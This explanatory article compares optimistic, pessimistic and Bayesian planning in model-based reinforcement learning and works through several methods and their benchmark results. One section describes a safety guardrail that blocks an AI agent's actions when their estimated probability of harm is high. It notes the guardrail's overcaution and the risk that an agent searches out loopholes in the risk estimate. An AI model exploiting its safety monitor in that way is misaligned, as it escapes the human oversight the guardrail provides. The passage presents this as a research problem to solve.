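Here $D$ is the diameter of the problem, the average number of steps the quickest policy needs to travel between the two most distant states. Apart from the logarithm, the loss grows with $\sqrt T$, as in the simpler calculation above. Jaksch and colleagues also show that every algorithm has problems on which its expected loss is at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$, so no algorithm can avoid $\sqrt T$ growth on all problems.

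### What the argument assumes

The inequality requires that the planner does not underrate the best plan. UCRL2 ensures this with high probability by using ranges wide enough to contain the true model. The highest score from an ensemble has no such guarantee. If five models have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all five underrate the best plan one time in 32. If their errors are identical, this happens half the time. The planner may then never try the best plan, and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

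Optimism also requires feedback on the planner's actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the planner always recognises its current state and sees the reward for each action. Real recordings can leave out the consequences of a bad plan. If a car cuts across a cyclist who brakes in time, the data may show only a quick turn, so the plan keeps its high score.

The lesson from one trial is useful only if similar trials follow. UCRL2 assumes that the rewards and probabilities stay fixed. Jaksch and colleagues also give a version that restarts its learning at intervals, for a world that changes a limited number of times. The bound on its loss grows with $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt T$.

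Finally, the planner must be able to recover from its errors. The UCRL2 bound is proportional to the diameter, which is finite only if the planner can get back from every state. If the planner wrecks a car and no action can restore it, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a starting state in which every action but one leads to a place of very low value. They note that no algorithm can be expected to guess the right action without prior knowledge, and they consider their results interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other.

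The result for the delivery robot changes if the danger on the path is a fall into the canal that permanently disables it. The best-case rule then averages 400 deliveries over 100 days, compared with 500 for staying on the road. Other researchers have proved that thorough exploration risks destruction in worlds with such traps, so some methods are optimistic about reward but pessimistic about safety.

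### Optimism with neural networks

UCRL2 keeps a table of states, which is impossible for a robot whose joints can take any angle. Searching over all plausible models and all policies together is then generally intractable. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, found a practical substitute called H-UCRL. For each number that describes the robot's state, they write the next value as

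$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1$$

where $\mu$ is the mean prediction for action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty about it, and $\beta$ sets the width of the plausible range. The planner treats $\eta$ as an extra control. In simulation it chooses both an action and, within the range, where that action leads. An ordinary planning algorithm can optimise the two together, and the robot then carries out only the real action.

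Unlike the planners that Villaflor and colleagues criticised, H-UCRL picks favourable outcomes only from epistemic uncertainty, not from randomness in the world. But it can be more optimistic than the best-case rule, because it can use a different favourable prediction at each step, while that rule scores a whole plan with a single model.

Curi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than UCRL2's. They show that the average loss shrinks towards zero when the learned model is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose error ranges are well understood, but their bound contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of steps in a trial. Neural networks do not generally give reliable error ranges, so these may need recalibrating before the argument applies.

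Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with a version of the average rule and with sampling a single model, using ensembles of five networks on simulated robots. In one task, the planner has to swing a pendulum upright, with a reward only near the top and a penalty for effort. With no penalty, all three methods succeeded. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the average rule succeeded only in some runs, and at 0.2 only H-UCRL succeeded. The average rule left the pendulum hanging because the expected reward for a swing, averaged over the models, was too small to outweigh the effort penalty.

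On two robot-arm tasks whose rewards guide the arm towards its goal, the three methods did equally well, so optimism did not help. When one of these tasks gave a reward only near the target, H-UCRL did better, especially with larger penalties. It also learned faster on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, even with no penalty. These results are averages over five training runs.

Sampling a single model did worse than theory had suggested. Curi and colleagues think this is because one network may be optimistic about some situations and pessimistic about others, and the planner has to use the same network for a whole trial. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Through Optimistic Thompson Sampling* (2024) describes a simpler way to run H-UCRL, by drawing several random values of $\eta$ at each simulated step and keeping the one that leads to the highest reward.

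Mete, Kumar and colleagues have adapted the 1982 method to world models, which are networks that simulate an environment so that a policy can train inside the simulation. They add a small term to the training loss of a world model called DreamerV3. The term makes transitions to better-than-expected outcomes more likely in the simulation. This change needs no ensemble or error ranges, and it lengthened training by about 20% in their timing test.

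On Atari100K, a set of 26 video games with about two hours of play allowed for each, optimism raised the mean score from 97% to 153%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player 100%. Two games, Up N Down and Krull, account for about 54 points of that gain. In Up N Down, the median score over the training runs rose from 14,185 to 51,325. In Krull, the mean doubled but the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215, so a few exceptional runs produced the gain. Optimism raised the mean score in 14 of the 26 games, lowered it in 11 and left one unchanged. With a second world model, STORM, the overall mean rose only from 76% to 81%.

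The amount of optimism mattered too. Mete and colleagues gave the extra term a weight of 0.0001, and a weight of 0.1 led to poor performance on a task with rare rewards.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a range of policies on recorded data and then lets them continue learning by trial and error. The policy trained for the highest predicted reward did best when the new task had different dynamics and rewards, while the policy trained to avoid uncertainty did best when the task was the same as in the recordings. The same pattern appeared in four other settings. The optimistic policy ignored uncertainty rather than seeking it out, so the experiment tests a milder form of optimism than H-UCRL's.

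### A plan carried out once

In all these experiments, the planner could fail and try again. The car at the roundabout may have only one attempt, and the best-case rule sends it across the central island. Even if the optimistic inequality holds here, it guarantees only that the loss is at most the overestimate, which can be as large as the loss from a crash. The guarantee becomes useful on later attempts, when the overestimate has shrunk.

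Optimism could still help earlier, while the planner trains in a simulator where crashes do no harm. A company with many cars could also use one car's crash to correct the models in all the others, although the passengers in the first car would still suffer the crash. The information is useful to the planner only if there are later attempts. If the delivery robot worked for a single day, the best-case rule would make 4 deliveries on average and the average rule 5. Over two days, the best-case rule would make 10.5 and the average rule 10, provided the robot survived the first day.

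## The case for pessimism

The delivery robot can make up for a day lost to a locked gate because it works again the next day with a corrected model. When a planner sets a drug dose or steers through its first roundabout, the first evidence of a mistake may be the harm it causes. Without repeated trials, the planner cannot correct its overestimate of the chosen plan, and the optimizer's curse biases its choice towards the plans it overestimates most.

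A pessimistic planner accepts a plan as good only if the plan scores well under every model that the data leave plausible. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, write this aim as

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \; J(\pi, m)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models consistent with the data and $J(\pi, m)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is right. The planner doesn't need to know which model is right, or even how probable each one is. This matters because the probabilities may be poor. In the roundabout example, the average rule drove the car into the island once model 1 had a posterior probability of 0.8, and recordings from a town without roundabouts give little reason to trust that figure.

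### The pessimistic inequality

Let $V(y)$ again be the true value of plan $y$, and let $L(y)$ be its pessimistic value, meaning its lowest score under any plausible model. If the true model is among the plausible ones, $L(y)$ is never above $V(y)$. The planner carries out $\hat y$, the plan with the highest pessimistic value, so

$$V(\hat y) \;\ge\; L(\hat y) \;\ge\; L(y^*)$$

where $y^*$ is the truly best plan. Subtracting each end from $V(y^*)$ gives

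$$V(y^*) - V(\hat y) \;\le\; V(y^*) - L(y^*)$$

Under pessimism, the loss is at most the amount by which the planner underestimates the best plan. Under optimism, the limit was the overestimate of the chosen plan, which the planner could reduce by carrying out that plan. The pessimistic limit depends on a plan that the planner may never try. But the best plan does not depend on the models' predictions, so searching through thousands of candidates cannot make this error larger.

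The first line also holds with any other plan in place of $y^*$. If the data include extensive driving by a competent driver, the pessimistic value of driving that way will be close to its true value, so the planner will do at least about as well as that driver.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved a version for sequences of decisions. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the data, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma$, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty has to be at least as large as the error in the estimate, for all states and actions at once. When it is, the loss is at most

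$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h, a_h)\big]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and the expectation follows the best policy, $\pi^*$. The factor of 2 appears because an estimate may already be too low by $\Gamma$ before the algorithm subtracts another $\Gamma$. The penalty is the bonus that an optimistic algorithm adds to unfamiliar actions, with its sign reversed.

A smaller penalty gives a tighter bound, as long as it still covers the error. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), penalties that depend only on the number of trials are overly pessimistic, because they allow for the greatest possible variation in results. Penalties that use the variation in the data avoid much of this excess pessimism.

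Pessimism is harder to get right than optimism in one respect. The optimistic inequality requires only that the planner does not underrate the best plan, which is fixed, whereas the pessimistic inequality requires that the planner does not overrate the plan it chooses, which could be any of them. If five models have independent errors, the chance that they all overrate a given plan is 1 in 32, the same as the chance that they all underrate it. But among 64 plans, the chance that all five overrate at least one is 87%.

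### Choosing a route from a logbook

Suppose the delivery robot must choose one permanent route using an old logbook. The main road has a true average of 5 deliveries a day and appears in the log on 100 days. Each of twenty back streets has a true average of 3 and appears on only one day. Daily results have a standard deviation of 2, so the log's average has a standard error of 0.2 for the main road and 2 for each back street.

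A planner that picks the highest average chooses a back street 96% of the time, because at least one of the twenty back streets probably has a high average by luck. If the planner first subtracts three standard errors from each average, which is 0.6 for the road and 6 for a back street, it chooses a back street about 0.2% of the time.

The inequality explains the difference. Whenever every average is within three standard errors of the truth, the pessimistic planner loses at most twice 0.6, or 1.2 deliveries a day. A back street would cost 2, so the planner must choose the road. For ordinary maximisation, let $\hat V$ be the log's average and $\tilde y$ the route with the highest average. Then

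$$V(y^*) - V(\tilde y) \;\le\; \big[V(y^*) - \hat V(y^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\tilde y) - V(\tilde y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the error on the best route, which Jin and colleagues call intrinsic uncertainty. The second, which they call spurious correlation, is the error on the chosen route, and the optimizer's curse tends to make it large. In the logbook the second bracket can be as large as 6, which raises the limit on the loss from 1.2 to 6.6. More days on the main road would barely lower that limit. Pessimism removes the second bracket, so having few records of bad routes does no harm.

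The bound can be useless when there is little data on the best route. If one of the back streets is really worth 8 deliveries a day, the bound becomes twice 6, or 12, but the robot would lose only 8 by making no deliveries. The pessimistic planner finds this street 12% of the time, compared with 72% for ordinary maximisation.

Jin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this weakness. For every algorithm there is some problem and dataset on which the loss averages at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy. Their bound for pessimism matches this limit apart from factors that grow with the number of steps and the complexity of the problem, so pessimism is close to the best possible rule for the worst case. Another rule can do much better in a particular case, as in the example of the valuable back street.

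### MOPO: subtracting a penalty

In 2020 two research groups independently applied pessimism to planners that learn a dynamics model from a fixed dataset. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduce the reward wherever the model may be wrong:

1. They train an ensemble of networks on the data. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and the reward.
2. Starting from states in the data, they simulate short sequences of actions with these networks.
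3. At each simulated step they replace the reward $r$ with $\tilde r = r - \lambda u$, where $u$ estimates the model's error at that state and action and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. They train a policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

If $u$ is never smaller than the true error and $\lambda$ is large enough, a policy's return in the penalised simulation is never above its true return. The inequality then applies, and the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

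$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \big[J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\epsilon(\pi)\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the true return of policy $\pi$ and $\epsilon(\pi)$ adds up $u$ along the path that the model predicts for it, with less weight on later steps. A policy can leave the familiar region if the extra return is worth the penalty.

The practical version has a weaker basis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty in such methods measures disagreement between the models. In the original method, $u$ is the largest standard deviation that any one network predicts, so it also includes randomness that more data would not remove. Chua and colleagues had warned that this predicted spread can take arbitrary values far from the data. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they set $\lambda$ by hand.

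The MOPO paper reports results on twelve datasets from D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for the method it was built on, which has no penalty. The penalty helped on eleven datasets. On the twelfth, which mixed expert and mediocre recordings of a hopping robot, it lowered the score from 56 to 24, while simple imitation of the recordings reached 112.

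Two further tests required behaviour that the recordings did not contain. In one, the recordings were of a simulated cheetah running, and the new task rewarded jumping. MOPO scored about 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded attempt and 2,971 without the penalty. In the other, a four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead, and the penalty raised the score from 14 to 2,531. A pessimistic planner can therefore learn behaviour that is not in its data if the models are accurate enough for that behaviour.

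### MOReL: stopping at the edge of the known

The other method divides actions into known and unknown, as R-max does. R-max sends every unknown action to an imaginary state with the maximum reward. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, send it to one with a very low reward:

1. They train four networks on the same data from different random starts. Each predicts the next state.
2. For each state and action, they measure the distance between the two predictions that are furthest apart. If it exceeds a threshold, the action counts as unknown in that state.
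3. They build a pessimistic copy of the world in which known actions have their predicted results, and every unknown action leads to a state called HALT. The planner can never leave HALT and receives a large negative reward there at every step.
4. They train a policy in this copy and use it in the real world.

With unlimited data and perfect planning, the loss against the best policy is at most

$$\frac{2R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{T}\big]$$

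where rewards lie between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$, each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and $T$ is the step at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. For $R_{max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, total returns lie between −100 and 100. If the best policy first needs an unknown action at step 500, the loss is at most 1.3. If it needs one at step 10, the bound is 181, which guarantees almost nothing. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the data can do much better.

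MOPO and MOReL treat a short unfamiliar stretch differently. Suppose a route has 99 familiar steps and one unfamiliar step in the middle. MOPO subtracts one large penalty for that step and still counts the reward from the steps after it. MOReL ends the simulated route there, however good the remaining steps are.

On the twelve D4RL datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4, far above MOPO, and had the highest score on five. Its weakness was its dependence on the data's coverage. The four-legged robot reached a return of 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy, but only 1,001 with recordings of random movements.

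Kidambi and colleagues also trained a policy directly in the learned model, without HALT. At first it often did as well as earlier methods, but for three of the four robots its real performance fell quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, as the policy learned to exploit the model's errors. With HALT, performance improved almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic copy never rose much above the real return.

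Researchers still use both designs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absorbing state like HALT but gives it a reward of zero. Ending a simulated rollout with zero reward discourages the planner only if the planner could have expected a positive reward from continuing.

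### Bounding the probability of harm

The same reasoning appears in research on the safety of powerful AI systems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a separate component that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm is too high. The true probability is hard to know because it depends on which theory of the world is right.

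They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is correct. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the correct one may lose. If the guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate will be at least as high as the true probability. Since some theories are far less plausible than others, the guardrail should use only those that fit the data reasonably well.

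To choose the plausible set, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose four theories have these probabilities:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total so far | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 100% | 1% |
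| 2 | 0.30 | 33% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.08 | 8.2% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.02 | 2% | 100% |

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the set contains theories 1 and 2, and the estimate of harm is 5%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it also contains theory 3, and the estimate is 40%. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it contains all four theories, and the estimate is 100%. The posterior average is 7.3%, so a "worst case" over too small a set can be less cautious than the average.

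Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action at every time, where $I^\alpha$ is the plausible set. The proof uses the fact that data rarely turn strongly against the theory that produced them. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below $\delta$ times its prior probability. It therefore stays above $\alpha$, which keeps the true theory in the set. The result doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution, so it covers an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. It does require the true theory to be among those considered.

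The guarantee can require a very small $\alpha$. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed slot machine. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable theories about the payouts. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. For the bound to hold with 95% probability, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000.

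Over 10,000 games, guardrails with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions and little reward. Guardrails with $\alpha$ near one rarely intervened, so explosions were frequent, and they usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Guardrails with intermediate values of $\alpha$ performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. No tested setting clearly improved on averaging.

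Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the open problems and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might limit it. They also ask how to keep an agent from finding loopholes in a learned estimate of risk. This is another instance of the optimizer's curse, because an agent that searches for rewarding actions will tend to find those whose danger the guardrail underestimates.

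Bengio's later work places the guardrail inside a larger design called Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that such a system check the actions of other AI systems and reject those whose probability of harm exceeds a threshold. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), released by his organisation LawZero, applies the check to the predictor's own answers. The guardrail withholds an answer if giving it, rather than staying silent, would raise the log-odds of harm by too much. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as a rise from 0.01% to 0.02%, roughly 0.7 in each case. The posterior also covers different interpretations of "harm".

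In this version, the designer allows for errors in the estimates by choosing a low threshold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a mathematical framework and a formal safety case. That is a different kind of evidence from testing whether a trained system's estimates of harm are accurate enough.

### Some model always predicts disaster

The main objection to the worst-case rule is that someone can nearly always construct a model that fits the data and predicts disaster. For example, a model might predict that the main road will collapse tomorrow, which is consistent with any log of past deliveries. A planner that rejects every plan that one of these models predicts will end in disaster cannot act, and inaction may also be disastrous under some model.

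There are three common replies. A designer can exclude models with little posterior probability, as Bengio and colleagues do. The planner can use a quantile, such as the second-lowest score, instead of the minimum. Or it can subtract an uncertainty penalty from the average. Suppose a plan scores 5 under models with 99% of the posterior probability and −50 under a model with the remaining 1%. The alternative is to do nothing, which scores 2 under every model. The last column shows the results if the improbable model predicts −5,000 instead of −50.

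| Rule | Score if the improbable model predicts −50 | Score if it predicts −5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all models | −50 | −5,000 |
| Worst case over the plausible set, $\alpha = 0.05$ | 5 | 5 |
| 5% quantile | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 4.45 | −45 |
| Average minus 0.25 standard deviations | 3.08 | −170 |

All the replies allow the plan in the first case, because each gives it a score above 2. In the second case, the plausible set and the quantile still allow the plan despite its 1% chance of a loss a hundred times larger, because they ignore everything below their cut-off. The average and the penalty reject it because they take the size of the loss into account, so an absurd model could still block a good plan under either rule by predicting a large enough loss.

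Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, consider the strict minimum too conservative and object that a single quantile discards what the other models predict. Their method keeps the $k$ models with the lowest values for each action and averages those values with weights proportional to $e^{-q/\lambda}$, where $q$ is the value under a model and $\lambda$ is a constant, so lower values get more weight. If one value is far below the rest and $\lambda$ is not large, that value gets nearly all the weight and the average is close to the strict minimum.

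An ensemble of five is unlikely to include a model that predicts the sudden collapse of the road, because training produces only models that fit the data in ordinary ways. But each member carries a fifth of the weight, so a planner that ignores the lowest score dismisses a prediction that has a 20% probability under its own approximation of the posterior.

None of these replies helps when reasonable models predict a poor result. Ni and colleagues trained an ensemble on data from only one arm of a two-armed slot machine. That arm paid out half the time, and the models disagreed roughly ten times as much about the other arm. With a large enough penalty, the agent always chose the familiar arm, even on machines where the other one paid out more often. The models that expected little from the untried arm fitted the data as well as the rest, so a cut-off designed to exclude absurd models would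 have kept them.

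## The case for averaging over the models

An agent that always pulls the familiar arm of a slot machine gives up whatever the other arm would have paid, even if most of its models rate that arm highly. On the Bayesian view, the agent should weigh each model by its probability and choose the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim P_D}\big[J(\pi, m)\big]$$

Here $P_D$ is the posterior over models given the dataset $D$, and $J(\pi, m)$ is again the return of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is right. If the posterior probabilities are right, no other rule can achieve a higher return on average.

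A correct posterior would also remove the optimizer's curse. A plan's average score would be its expected value given the data, so the chosen plan would do as well on average as its score predicted. But with an ensemble of five independent models and 64 equally good plans, the average rule overrated its choice by one standard deviation.

Averaging has a weaker guarantee than the other two rules. As with ordinary maximisation in the logbook example, its loss is at most the underestimate of the best plan plus the overestimate of the chosen plan. Optimism removes the underestimate and pessimism removes the overestimate. Averaging keeps both, although the underestimate is smaller than it could be under pessimism, and the overestimate is smaller than it could be under optimism. Ni and colleagues use the same two errors to limit the loss of a Bayesian policy. They also prove that on some datasets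 the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy by a definite margin. Their proof uses a slot machine constructed so that its data rarely include the better arm, so it doesn't show how common such datasets are.

### Policies that update their beliefs

A planner that averages can commit to one plan, or it can account for what it will learn along the way. A Bayes-adaptive policy does the latter, choosing each action based on everything it has observed so far and on what it will learn from the action.

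Duff set out the underlying decision process in 2002. It adds the agent's belief $b$, a probability for each model, to the ordinary state $s$. After action $a$ leads to reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent multiplies the probability of each model by the probability that the model gave to this result, then rescales:

$$b'(m) \;\propto\; b(m)\; m(r, s' \mid s, a)$$

With a fixed number of steps left, the best achievable value satisfies

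$$V(s, b) = \max_a \; \mathbb{E}_{m \sim b}\,\mathbb{E}_{(r, s') \sim m}\big[\,r + V(s', b')\,\big]$$

The new belief $b'$ appears on the right-hand side, so an action can be worth taking for its information alone. For example, if the delivery robot works for only one day, a Bayes-adaptive policy takes the road, but if the robot works for two, the policy tries the untested canal path first. The best-case rule takes the path in both cases and the worst-case rule in neither.

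Researchers also describe this problem as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. In an epistemic POMDP, the hidden part is which model is right. Ni and colleagues write the full state as a pair $(s, m)$, in which the agent sees $s$ and the model $m$ stays the same for the whole episode. The hidden variable represents only the agent's ignorance, since the real world does not pick a model at random.

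In *Reflect-then-Plan* (2025), Jeong, Wang and colleagues credit Ghosh and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2021. It is a Bayes-adaptive problem that emphasizes performance in a single test episode rather than learning over a long period. In 2022 Ghosh and colleagues pointed out that offline reinforcement learning fits this description, because a fixed dataset usually covers only part of the environment. A fixed policy can use information gathered after training only if it has a memory, because otherwise its actions depend only on the current state.

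### A slot machine with an untried arm

Suppose arm 0 of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.5. The agent has no data on arm 1 and considers every payout probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a single pull, the arms are equally good, since the average probability for arm 1 is also 0.5.

With two pulls, the agent should try arm 1 first. That pull yields an average reward of 0.5. If it succeeds, the agent's estimate for arm 1 rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again. If it fails, the estimate falls to 1/3 and the agent switches to arm 0. The second pull therefore yields an average of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = 0.583$, for a total of 1.083, compared with 1 for pulling arm 0 twice.

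With 100 pulls the gain is much larger. Always taking arm 0 earns 50 on average. Suppose the agent instead tries arm 1 ten times and then commits to whichever arm looks better. The ten trials earn 5 on average. Under the uniform prior, every number of payouts $k$ from 0 to 10 is equally likely, with probability 1/11, and the agent's estimate for arm 1 becomes $(k+1)/12$. For $k$ up to 5 this is at most one half, so the agent takes arm 0. For $k$ from 6 to 10, the agent keeps arm 1. The average return is

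$$5 + 90\cdot\frac{1}{11}\left(6\cdot\frac12 + \frac{7+8+9+10+11}{12}\right) = 5 + 90 \cdot 0.6136 \approx 60.2$$

An agent that knew the true probability in advance would average 62.5, so ten trials recover most of the possible gain. A single trial gives an average of 58.3, and fifty trials give 56.1. A fully Bayes-adaptive policy would reconsider after every pull and stop early after a run of failures, so it would do at least as well as committing to one, ten or fifty trials.

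The return depends on how good arm 1 really is:

| True probability for arm 1 | Ten trials, then commit | Always arm 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 45.1 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 47.1 | 50 |
| 0.55 | 52.8 | 50 |
| 0.7 | 67.3 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 99.0 | 50 |

The worst-case rule compares 45 with 50 and stays with arm 0. Averaging accepts a possible loss of 5 for a possible gain of nearly 50. (The sum would change if one pull of arm 1 could end the game.)

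Ni and colleagues tested the last five of these probabilities with trained networks. Their dataset contained 1,000 pulls, all of arm 0. They trained an agent with a memory on an ensemble of reward models, without an uncertainty penalty, and compared it with agents trained with a penalty. The unpenalised agent briefly tried arm 1 and then settled on the better arm. It did slightly worse than the most heavily penalised agents when arm 1 was worse than arm 0, and clearly better when arm 1 was better.

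In this experiment, the networks' predictions for arm 1 came from their random starting weights and the way they extrapolated from arm 0, not from a chosen uniform prior. The predictions happened to range from worse than arm 0 to better. If every network had predicted 0.4 for arm 1, the agent would never have tried it and would have missed the better arm, just as a pessimistic planner would.

### NEUBAY: averaging without a penalty

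Ni and colleagues extended this approach to simulated robots with a method called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian":

1. They train 128 networks on the dataset and keep the 100 that predict held-out data best.
2. They pick a random point in a recording and one of the networks, and let the policy continue from that point in the network's simulation. The network stays the same until the simulation ends.
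3. At each simulated step they measure how much the 100 networks disagree. They stop the simulation if the disagreement exceeds the highest value found anywhere in the dataset, or if the episode ends.
4. They train the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policy has a memory that covers the whole episode.

Because each simulation uses a single network, the policy can learn to identify that network from recent events. It can then use the same ability to identify which predictions hold in the real task.

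Without a penalty, the main danger is overestimation. A simulation of $H$ steps values an action by adding up the simulated rewards and then an estimate $Q$ of all the reward still to come:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \gamma^{\,j}\, \hat r_{t+j+1} \;+\; \gamma^{H} Q(\hat h_{t+H}, \hat a_{t+H})$$

Here $\hat r$ is a simulated reward, $\hat h$ the history up to that point, $\hat a$ the policy's next action and $\gamma$ the discount per step. The policy tends to choose actions with a high $Q$, and in unfamiliar states many of those high values are errors. Training may also use the estimate at the end of a simulation without correcting it, and any overestimate there then spreads back to earlier actions.

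Longer simulations shrink this error, because $\gamma^H$ falls as $H$ grows. Ni and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and compared their stopping rule with several fixed simulation lengths on the twelve D4RL datasets of walking, running and hopping robots. The scores are on the same scale as before.

| Length of simulation | Weight on the final estimate | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 97% | 14.8 |
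| 10 steps | 90% | 24.8 |
| 256 steps | 8% | 70.6 |
| Until the networks disagree too much | varies | 80.1 |

NEUBAY reverses the usual practice of MOPO and its successors, which keep simulations short so that the models' errors don't build up, and rely on the penalty to hold the value estimates down. NEUBAY needs long simulations, so it has to control the build-up of errors in other ways. One is layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed size. This limits how much a single step can change the predicted state, so over $H$ steps the prediction can drift by at most $H$ times that limit. Without layer normalisation, the worst simulations ran out of control in 16 of 18 tests.

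The stopping rule, the other safeguard, has to be loose. When Ni and colleagues stopped simulations at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset instead of the maximum, most lasted no more than about ten steps and the mean score fell from 80.1 to 22.5. MOReL also stops where its models disagree, but it imposes a large negative reward there. NEUBAY keeps its estimate of future reward at the stopping point, so it does not penalize the policy for reaching unfamiliar states.

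The number of networks also matters. The mean score was 71.6 with 20 networks and 65.9 with five. Chua and colleagues had found five networks sufficient for their planner, but that planner could keep collecting data and correct its models.

### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with published results on four groups of datasets. NeoRL uses the same kinds of robot as D4RL, but its recordings come from more predictable policies and so cover fewer situations. In Adroit, a simulated robot hand manipulates a pen, a door and a hammer. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and gets a reward only at the goal.

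| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY | MOPO, tuned | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 70.3 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 28.5 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 13.5 | 35.2 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.9 | not reported | 64.9 |

NEUBAY did better than MOPO in every group where both have results, but the best conservative method had a higher average than NEUBAY in all four groups. NEUBAY had the highest mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those leads were statistically significant.

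Its success depended on the kind of data. On 11 datasets of poor behaviour, it was among the best methods on 5, counting statistical ties. On 7 datasets with better behaviour and a moderate range of situations, it was among the best on 5. On the remaining 15, which had fairly good behaviour but a narrow range of situations, it was among the best on only 3. This partly matches the slot machine example, where the unseen arm is worth trying when the familiar one is poor. When the recorded behaviour is already good, there is less to gain by departing from it, and narrow data give the models less to learn from.

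On recordings of a mediocre policy controlling the hopping robot, a moderate penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Over all twelve D4RL datasets, however, the same penalty raised the mean score only from 80.1 to 80.4, and the strongest penalty cut it to 57.4.

NEUBAY failed most clearly on AntMaze, but pessimism did not help there. NEUBAY scored almost nothing on the two datasets from the largest maze, where the robot often stayed near the start or ran into walls. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the rare rewards and to how hard it is to model a robot that keeps touching the ground and the walls. On the other four maze datasets, even a slight penalty reduced the mean score from 43.2 to 5.0.

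Removing the policy's memory tests whether its ability to adapt matters. On the four easier maze datasets, the mean score fell from 43.2 to 1.3, presumably because the robot has to work out the layout as it goes. On D4RL the mean fell only to 75.8, and on NeoRL it rose from 64.7 to 66.8. For running and walking robots, then, a fixed policy that does well on average across the models is nearly as good as one that adapts, so most of NEUBAY's success with them doesn't come from the try-and-switch behaviour that makes averaging attractive in the slot machine example.

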